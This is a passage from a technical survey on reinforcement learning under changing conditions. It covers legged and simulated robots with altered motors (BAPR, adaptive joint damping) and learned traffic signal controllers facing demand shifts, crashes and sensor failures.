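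Part of that advantage could come from the ten steps of memory, which the second policy lacked. But a version that kept the memory and estimated a single strength for the whole robot reached just 82% of the full method's performance, so knowing which motor is weak does help. All these results come from simulation, and most tests held each motor's strength fixed throughout an episode, so they provide little evidence about the gradual wear that motivated the method.

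An explicit change detector adds less when the change is quick to identify. SeCBAD only slightly outperformed a plain memory network when one transition was enough to identify the new context, and a dead motor is nearly that easy to detect. A detector that remembers thousands of steps is more useful for small, lasting shifts. An average over 50 steps has an error of about a seventh of the noise in one step, so a policy with a 50-step window can't reliably notice a shift much smaller than that, however long it lasts. A shift that small may not matter for balance, but the operator could use it to find a joint that needs repair.

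A detector is also useful when a change lies outside the training range. Policies sometimes cope with such changes, as with the 12 kg load, but this is not guaranteed. A test of whether any known condition fits the data can at least trigger a practised fallback, such as the blind walking of the robot that stopped using its camera data.

### BAPR and the four sign-flips

The revised version of BAPR deals with abrupt but highly structured changes. Zhang and colleagues simulated the half-cheetah, a running robot with six motors, under four regimes. In each, three motors did the opposite of what the controller commanded: the first three, the last three, the odd-numbered three, or the even-numbered three. Each regime lasted 250 steps, so a 1,000-step episode covered all four, and the robot kept moving through each switch without a reset.

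Let $G_z$ be a diagonal matrix with −1 for each reversed motor in regime $z$ and +1 for the others. If the controller commands $a$, the motors receive $G_z a$, apart from a little noise. BAPR has a single policy $\pi_r$, which finished its training in one reference regime $r$. When it infers that regime $\hat z$ holds, it commands

$$a_t = G_{\hat z}\, G_r\, \pi_r(s_t).$$

If the inferred regime is correct, the regime's sign reversal cancels $G_{\hat z}$, because reversing a sign twice restores it. The motors then receive $G_r \pi_r(s_t)$, as in the reference regime. A controller that always identified the regime correctly would therefore move the robot as if no switch had happened.

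To infer the regime, BAPR uses five networks to estimate, from two successive states, which signals the motors received. It compares these estimates with the signals each regime would have produced from the command, and updates a probability for each regime. The update resembles that of the two-mode agent described earlier, with an assumed switching probability of 0.002 per step and some extra forgetting. BAPR then acts as if the most probable regime were the current one.

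Zhang and colleagues compared it with SAC (soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm), a recurrent version of ESCP, and RE-SAC without its regularization. Every method trained ten policies, with 8.4 million steps for each:

| Controller | Return with switches | Return with one regime per episode |
|---|---|---|
| BAPR's policy, told the true regime | 3,422 | 3,433 |
| BAPR | 3,297 | 3,404 |
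| RE-SAC without regularization | 2,360 | 2,436 |
| SAC | 2,287 | 2,383 |
| Recurrent ESCP | 2,046 | 2,117 |
| BAPR's policy without correction | 340 | 560 |

BAPR first identified the new regime a median of three steps after a switch. That speed explains little of its lead over SAC, because the lead was about 1,010 with switches and 1,021 without them. SAC had to learn one gait that worked under all four regimes, while BAPR could use a gait made for a single regime.

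Zhang and colleagues registered a combined test of success before the experiment, and BAPR failed it. BAPR's average lead over SAC was clear, with a 95% confidence interval from 392 to 1,628. But the test also required BAPR to beat SAC with at least 8 of the 10 trained policies and in at least 24 of 30 combinations of policy and test schedule. It did so with 7 policies and in 23 combinations. BAPR's policy, when given the true regime, also had to beat SAC by at least 10% in at least 8 of the 10 cases, and it did so in 7.

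In the three cases where BAPR lost, its policy was hardly better than SAC's even when it was given the true regime, so faster detection could not have helped much. Five further policies all beat SAC and ESCP, by average margins of more than 1,500, but they were tested on the original schedules. BAPR seems to be better on average, but a single training run can still produce a mediocre gait.

BAPR also had extra information in this comparison. It was given the four possible sign patterns, and its networks were trained on 178,000 transitions labelled with the true regime. In a second experiment, a competing SAC policy received the same regime probabilities as an input. The task was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves towards a target and returns closer to zero are better. The SAC policy scored −14.4 and BAPR scored −6.8, with BAPR ahead for all five trained policies. BAPR kept its advantage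 when the regimes swapped the two motors as well as reversing them. With this kind of structure, correcting the command by a formula works better than leaving the policy to learn the correction. The same comparison on the half-cheetah was inconclusive.

None of these results came from a robot whose run could end in a fall, so BAPR is untested on the robots for which a few wrong steps would matter most. On the four-legged Ant, policies corrected with the true regime had an average return of 4,511, compared with 2,589 for separate robust SAC policies. But only one of the three corrected policies avoided early termination, so Zhang and colleagues did not test BAPR's own inference. On Hopper and Walker2d, every episode ended before the first switch, which left no way to test adaptation.

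Sign-flips are also unusually easy to undo. An agent can compensate for a weakened motor by scaling up the commands to it, as Nguyen and Huynh's agent does, but only up to the motor's limit, and no command can move a dead one.

### Why 98.55% accuracy does not determine the return

BAPR identified the regime correctly at 98.55% of steps, so it was wrong at 14 or 15 steps in a 1,000-step episode. It was nearly always wrong in the first two steps after a switch because it can use only completed transitions. Over the first eight steps after a switch, it was wrong 46.8% of the time, or for nearly four steps. Each episode had three switches, so these eight-step periods contained about 11 of the wrong steps.

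The harm also depends on what the motors are doing. Zhang and colleagues show that a wrong regime changes the motor signals by an error $e_t$ with

$$\|e_t\|^2 = 4 \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{wrong signs}} q_{t,j}^2 ,$$

where $q_{t,j}$ is the policy's command to motor $j$. If the command is 0.9, the motor's signal is off by 1.8, but if the command is 0.05, it is off by only 0.1. Mistaking the regime that reverses the first three motors for the one that reverses the last three sends all six the wrong way, and so does confusing the two alternating sets. Other mistakes affect only two or four.

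An error can have consequences long after the robot has identified the regime, because the robot may be badly placed for its next steps. Let $Q^{O}_t(x,v)$ be the expected total reward from step $t$ onwards if the motors receive $v$ in state $x$ and the controller knows the true regime from then on. The gap between BAPR's expected return $J_C$ and that of a controller that always knows the regime, $J_O$, is then

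$$J_C - J_O = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^{O}_t(x_t, v^{C}_t) - Q^{O}_t(x_t, v^{O}_t)\,\big],$$

where $v^C_t$ is the signal under BAPR and $v^O_t$ the correct one, both in the states that BAPR actually visits. Accuracy counts every wrong step equally, while this sum weights each by its effect on everything that follows.

In the half-cheetah experiment, the gap was 125 units of reward per episode, or about 8.6 units for each of the 14.5 wrong steps. That is two and a half times the robot's normal reward per step. A robot that can fall could lose the reward from the rest of the episode after one error.

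Higher accuracy does not guarantee a higher return. On Reacher, using only the latest transition gave 51% accuracy and a return of −6.5, while accumulating evidence over time gave 81% accuracy and a return of −6.8. The difference in return was within the margin of error. Many of the mistakes without accumulation may have come when the arm was nearly still and the commands were small. There is little evidence about the regime at those moments, and a wrong sign does little harm.

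### A learned gait with an adaptive controller

BAPR keeps the policy fixed and corrects its commands on the way to the motors. A tutorial by Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, does the same without a list of known regimes. They trained a half-cheetah to run with SAC, then halved the damping in all six joints, as might happen after lubrication. The robot's performance dropped sharply because the torques the policy had learned were wrong for the looser joints. The gait was still good, so a policy that chose joint angles instead of torques would still have chosen the right ones.

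Their second version does this. The policy outputs a desired angle $r$ for each joint, and a simple controller turns it into an action:

$$a = k_r\, r + k_\theta\, \theta + k_{\dot\theta}\, \dot\theta .$$

Here $\theta$ is the joint's angle and $\dot\theta$ its speed. If the joint behaves roughly like a damped spring with natural frequency $\omega$ and damping coefficient $\zeta$, the last term changes its total damping from $2\zeta\omega$ to $2\zeta\omega - k_{\dot\theta}$. Halving $\zeta$ reduces the natural damping to $\zeta\omega$, where $\zeta$ is the value before halving, so setting $k_{\dot\theta} = -\zeta\omega$ restores the old motion exactly.

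The controller doesn't receive this value as input. It has a linear model of how the joints responded before the change. At each step, it compares the model's prediction with what happened and adjusts $k_{\dot\theta}$ slightly to reduce the error. With this adjustment, the robot ran well again. The same controller with fixed coefficients did only slightly better than the original policy.

This system has no component that detects changes, so it might follow slow wear as well as a sudden change, though Vernade and colleagues tested only a sudden one. They also made the problem easier by letting the controller adjust only the coefficient that compensates for damping. The linear model's longer predictions were useless because the robot's feet hit the ground, so they restarted the model from the robot's real state at every step. This gave up the theoretical guarantees that adaptive control has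 for linear systems. They present the combination as an illustration of one possible solution, and list detecting changes and retaining useful knowledge among the open problems for learners that keep updating their policy.

Both this controller and BAPR rely on the old gait still working once the motors respond properly, which it does after lubrication or a reversed signal. If a knee motor fails, the robot needs a different gait, such as walking on three legs, and must have learned it beforehand.

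## Traffic control

A traffic signal has more time to respond to a change than a walking robot does. If it responds badly to a road crash, queues grow for a few minutes, but it can clear them later. However, its sensors detect only part of the traffic, and many changes are over within an hour or two.

### Signal control as an MDP

Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control*, give a typical formulation for a single junction. The state contains the current phase (the set of movements that have a green light), how long it has lasted, and the queue and traffic density on the roads that each phase serves. Every five seconds, the controller either keeps the current phase or changes to another. A phase must last at least 10 seconds and at most about 50.

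The cost is waiting time. If $w_{v,t}$ is the time that vehicle $v$ has spent waiting on its approach road by step $t$, the total waiting time and the reward are

$$W_t = \sum_v w_{v,t}, \qquad r_t = W_t - W_{t+1}.$$

Suppose three cars have waited 40, 20 and 10 seconds. If the first one drives off and the others each wait 5 seconds longer, $W_t$ falls from 70 to 40 and the reward is 30. Without discounting, this reward would be useless, because the rewards over a whole run add up to the difference between the first and last values of $W_t$, whatever happened in between. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the total is

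$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t = W_0 - (1-\gamma) \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} W_t ,$$

so the best policy keeps waiting times low throughout.

The transition kernel covers everything that happens between two decisions, including how many vehicles arrive, so a change in demand changes the kernel even if the roads stay the same. The sensors also miss much of the true state. For example, they may show identical queues at two junctions while a line of cars is approaching only one of them.

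### Sorting the changes

Crashes, lane closures and sensor failures are switches. Daily demand is a cycle, and long-term growth in traffic is drift.

| Change | Pattern | Size compared with noise | How long it lasts | Is the cause hidden? | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Switch, then another when the road clears | Large nearby, small a few streets away | Minutes to hours | Until someone reports it | Clear where queues form |
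| Lane closure for roadworks | Switch | Large nearby | Days to months | Usually not, since the city plans it | Clear |
| Sensor failure | Switch in the readings, not in the traffic | Often large | Until repair | Yes, without self-diagnosis | Sometimes misleading |
| Daily demand | Cycle | Large | Hours per peak | Mostly not, since a clock predicts it | Clear |
| Traffic growth | Drift | Tiny per day | Years | Not if the city keeps its counts | Weak and slow |

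Only some of these changes are hidden. If the controller's state includes the time and the day of the week, the morning rush is not a change-point. A departure from the usual pattern, such as a rush that starts half an hour early, is still hidden. A crash is hidden only until the control center enters it, when it becomes part of the state.

A crash also takes longer to detect from farther away. Suppose 10 vehicles a minute normally arrive from one road, at random and independently, and a crash cuts this to 5. The delay rule for CUSUM gives a detection time of about 6 minutes, with one false alarm per week. If the flow on a street farther away falls only from 10 to 9, detection takes about three hours, and the road may be clear again by then. Real arrivals are less regular because other signals bunch vehicles together, so both delays would probably be longer.

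When a sensor fails, the transition kernel changes abruptly even though the traffic has not, because the controller's state consists of sensor readings. A sensor stuck at zero makes a road look empty, so the controller may give that road as little green time as the rules allow.

### Storing a policy for each traffic pattern

RL-CD, the context-detection system mentioned earlier from which later model banks developed, is also an early attempt to handle changing traffic. It comes from *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006). Like MBCD, it acts on the stored model that currently predicts best and creates a new one when all of them predict badly, so it detects changes itself.

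The simulated network was a grid of nine junctions with two unbalanced traffic flows. Each controller received a three-level reading of how full its incoming roads were and chose one of three preset signal plans. da Silva and colleagues reported that RL-CD outperformed two standard learning algorithms.

Later tests were less favorable to RL-CD. In *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019) ran it on random MDPs that changed once, halfway through 2,000 steps. It created more than four models for two regimes and collected a reward of about 91, while ordinary Q-learning collected 287. RL-CD's results depend heavily on the error threshold for creating a model, so a different threshold might have helped.

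The paper's own method, Context Q-learning, stores a separate table of action values for each regime. It applies a change-point test to the sequence of states and rewards, and moves to the next table when the test detects a change. On the same random MDPs, it collected a reward of 366.

They then simulated a single junction with four incoming lanes. Each of the 324 states combined the current phase with each lane's queue (low, medium or high), and the controller chose a green time between 20 and 70 seconds. Traffic volume changed once, halfway through a million simulated seconds. The long-run cost, based on queue lengths, was about 1,100 for Context Q-learning and 1,400 for ordinary Q-learning, which used a single table for both regimes.

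This controller also detects the change, but it needs the order of the regimes in advance because an alarm only triggers a move to the next table and doesn't identify the new regime. If two regimes alternate, one false alarm or missed change leaves the controller using the wrong table in every segment until another error corrects it. In tests on the smallest random MDPs, the detector raised no false alarms but missed a quarter of the changes.

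The segments were also unrealistically long. Half a million seconds is nearly six days of steady traffic, or between 7,000 and 25,000 decisions. A two-hour rush allows only 100 to 360 decisions, too few to try each of the table's 3,564 state-action pairs even once. A signal can't learn a rush-hour policy from scratch in that time, so it has to keep what it learns from one day to the next.

### Sensors that reveal the change

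Alegre and colleagues measured how much changing traffic harms ordinary learners. They simulated a grid of 16 junctions, each with its own Q-learning controller. In one traffic pattern, equal numbers of vehicles traveled north–south and west–east. In the other, the total was the same, but three times as many vehicles traveled west–east as north–south. The pattern switched every 20,000 time steps, or about 4,000 decisions. The controllers had no change detector and kept learning throughout.

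Before the first switch, the learning controllers reduced total waiting time to about 500 seconds, compared with about 2,200 for a fixed timetable. Their performance after that depended on their sensors. Controllers that measured both queues and traffic density did badly after the first switch but soon recovered, and their waiting times hardly changed at the third switch, when the unbalanced pattern returned. Controllers that measured only queues had to relearn that pattern because they had overwritten the old values. When they also measured queues in 4 levels instead of 10, waiting times after one switch were up to three times as high.

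Density shows how many vehicles are approaching, so the two traffic patterns probably produced different states. A learner could then store what it learned about each pattern in a different part of the same table. The better sensors partly revealed a previously hidden change, and the controller didn't need a separate policy for each regime.

However, controllers with more detailed states took longer to learn at the start. With ten density levels for each of two phases, their tables have a hundred times as many states. Alegre and colleagues conclude that better sensors may help more than better learning algorithms. This is plausible for shifts in demand, but they didn't test crashes or blocked lanes, which may look like ordinary congestion at first.

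### Demand patterns outside the training data

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (March 2026), Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues compared a learned controller with actuated control, a stronger baseline than a fixed timetable. In actuated control, which is the usual practice, vehicle detectors extend or end a green light within preset limits. The researchers optimized the actuated controller for each demand pattern before testing it.

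The learned controller received the number of vehicles in each lane and chose among eight pairs of compatible phases, subject to the safety rules of real signals. It cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the direction of travel, on a demand pattern used in its training.

Kwesiga and colleagues trained one version on pattern A alone and another on patterns A, B and C. They measured differences between patterns on a scale where 0 means identical. On pattern E, which differed from A by 0.22, both versions beat actuated control for most movements. On pattern D, which differed from A by 0.60, the version trained only on A caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound traffic. The version trained on three patterns still beat actuated control for most movements, although two left turns with little traffic had slightly longer delays.

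Kwesiga and colleagues describe this second version as robust to highly dissimilar demand. But its training data included pattern B, which differed from the test pattern, D, by only 0.35. Broader training may have helped mainly by including a pattern closer to the test one, which would be useful but doesn't guarantee good performance on an unfamiliar pattern.

Neither version detects changes. The researchers trained one for varied demand and tested the other on it without such training. Each test kept a single demand pattern throughout, so the results show how a controller performs in a new regime but not how it responds to a switch.

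Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, tested a controller under milder and more predictable variation, in a simulation of a junction in Kuwait based on real hourly traffic counts. The controller reduced average delay by 34% compared with actuated control. It kept its advantage when demand was 15% higher or lower, and when he moved it from weekday to weekend traffic. It has no change detector, and the largest of these changes, the switch to weekend traffic, could be predicted from a calendar.

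### Learned controllers and crashes

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) compared four learned controllers on an artificial grid and four simulated networks based on parts of Cologne and Ingolstadt. In each simulated hour, two incidents blocked lanes at random places and times. Drivers could learn of an incident, change lanes and reroute, so congestion spread through the network.

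The table shows average travel times in seconds, without and with incidents, for two of the learned controllers and two simple alternatives. In IDQN, each junction learns independently. In FMA2C, regional managers set goals for the junctions. The greedy rule gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. The figures for the learned controllers come from their best periods of training.

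| Network | Fixed timetable | Greedy rule | IDQN | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 16 junctions | 205 → 214 | 145 → 161 | 146 → 192 | 216 → 234 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | 76 → 117 | 135 → 158 | 92 → 150 | 88 → 127 |
| Cologne, 8 junctions | 115 → 129 | 85 → 93 | 86 → 102 | 98 → 109 |
| Ingolstadt, 21 junctions | 295 → 309 | 302 → 334 | 243 → 263 | 253 → 282 |

When there were incidents, a learned controller was the fastest only in the largest network. In the three-junction Cologne network, the fixed timetable beat every learned controller, with or without incidents.

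None of the controllers detects incidents. Nguyen and colleagues trained versions with and without incidents, and those trained without them often did better in tests that included them. They suggest that the other versions had overfitted to the particular incidents in their training. By contrast, Rodrigues and Azevedo found in 2019 that, at a single junction, controllers trained with incidents coped better than conventional ones.

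Online learning didn't reliably solve the problem either. When IDQN moved from a grid without incidents to one with them, its travel time jumped from about 150 to nearly 400 seconds, then improved but stayed erratic. The incidents were different every hour, so the segments, in piecewise-stationary terms, were too short for IDQN to learn any one regime.

### Planning with a learned model of the network

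The same team later published a controller that predicts the effects of its decisions. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, trained neural networks to predict queues and waiting times across a road network for any choice of signal phases. Every 10 seconds, the controller works as follows:

1. It starts with a provisional plan for all junctions.
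2. It takes one junction at a time, tries other sequences of phases there, and predicts their effect on the whole network.
3. It accepts a new sequence only if the predicted total cost falls.
4. It stops when further passes bring little improvement, applies the first phase of the plan and discards the rest.

The simulation immediately gives the controller the location of each incident and the number of lanes it blocks, but not how long it will last, so the controller doesn't detect incidents itself. The training data included random incidents, and the model doesn't change during operation.

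It had the lowest average travel time in every incident scenario on a 16-junction grid. In the worst scenario, which included a full road closure that lasted until the end of the run, vehicles took 208 seconds on average, compared with 282 under MaxPressure (a rule that compares the queues before and after a junction), 349 under the fixed timetable and 573 under IDQN. On the Ingolstadt network, its average was 233 seconds, compared with 308 for the best of five learned controllers without a predictive model.

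Better handling of incidents explains only part of this advantage. On the grid, the new controller beat MaxPressure by an average of 34 seconds with incidents and 22 seconds without them. The Ingolstadt tests included no incident-free runs to compare.

Telling the controller about incidents also helped surprisingly little. When Nguyen and colleagues withheld this information, the average travel time on the grid rose by 2.1 seconds, mostly in the worst scenario, but there was no clear effect on Ingolstadt. A blocked lane soon produces unusual queues, and the controller replans from the queues it measures, so a late report would probably do little harm, at least for incidents like those in the training data.

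Measuring queues farther back from the stop line mattered much more. In Ingolstadt, most lanes at the stop line are short, and the usual measurements miss the part of a long queue that extends beyond them. Adding measurements farther back reduced the average travel time from 310 to 268 seconds under MaxPressure and from 306 to 233 under the predictive controller. Better sensors were also a large part of the solution in the experiments by Alegre and colleagues. Predicting traffic with conventional models instead of neural networks made travel times in Ingolstadt 31% to 34% longer.

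The 2026 results also complicate the earlier finding about training with incidents. For each of the five other learned controllers, the researchers reported whichever version did better in the tests, the one trained with incidents or the one trained without them. On the grid, four of the five did better when trained without incidents, but on Ingolstadt, four did better when trained with them.

### When neighboring signals learn too

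In a network, a signal's environment can change even if demand and roads stay the same. Abdoos, Mozayani and Bazzan (2011) explain in *Traffic light control in non-stationary environments based on multi agent Q-learning* that each controller adapts to changes caused by the other controllers.

Take two neighboring signals, and suppose that the joint kernel $P(s' \mid s,a,b)$ never changes, where $a$ is the first signal's action and $b$ the second's. If the second signal follows policy $\pi_t$ at step $t$, the first one faces the kernel

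$$P_t(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_t(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b).$$

$P_t$ changes whenever the neighbor's policy changes. For any state and action, the total change in the transition probabilities is at most the total change in the neighbor's action probabilities in that state. A neighbor that learns slowly therefore causes slow drift.

Q-learning changes a signal's policy in small jumps. With two actions and 5% random exploration, a signal takes the action with the higher estimated value in a given state 97.5% of the time. When the other action's estimate becomes higher, the probability of taking the first action falls to 2.5%. The change is abrupt in that state, but a signal may have thousands of states, so the traffic reaching a neighboring signal mostly changes gradually.

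When neighbouring signal controllers are also learning, the changes they cause break the strict definition of a piecewise-stationary MDP, because the agent influences them. A signal that clears its own queue quickly sends more vehicles to the next junction, whose controller then learns a different policy and sends back different traffic.

Detecting changes and restarting could make the environment even less stationary. A signal that deletes its policy after an alarm starts to behave almost at random, which abruptly changes the environment for its neighbors. Their detectors may then raise alarms too, and the restarts could spread through the network.

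It is unclear how much harm simultaneous learning does in practice. Alegre and colleagues thought it was a minor obstacle on their grid and expected a larger effect in more complex networks. They ran no experiment in which only one signal kept learning, so they could not isolate the effect. The predictive controller avoids the problem because it plans for all junctions together with a fixed model.

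### How well traffic fits the model

Among traffic changes, an unreported crash most closely matches a piecewise-stationary MDP. The change is abrupt, its cause is hidden from the controller, and it affects nearby queues. But the disruption rarely lasts long enough for the controller to learn a new policy, so the controller needs a suitable response in advance. For most other changes, the controller could get much of the information it needs from a clock, a roadworks schedule or past traffic counts.

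These studies don't yet show whether a change detector would help a controller handle crashes. Context Q-learning has one, but its traffic test covered only a single change in demand at one junction. The controllers in the incident studies either made no attempt to detect a crash or received that information from the simulator. Withholding the information had only a small effect, which suggests that a detector may add little when queue measurements are good.

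Sensor failures may be a better use for one, because they make the queue measurements themselves wrong. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Jiang and colleagues that switches to a fixed cycle of phases when its observations become unreliable, much as the four-legged robot walks without vision when its camera fails.

All of these studies tested their controllers only in simulation, even those that used real street layouts or traffic counts. In their 2025 comparison, Nguyen and colleagues write that learned signal control remains largely undeployed and conclude that the methods they tested are not ready for reliable use on real streets.
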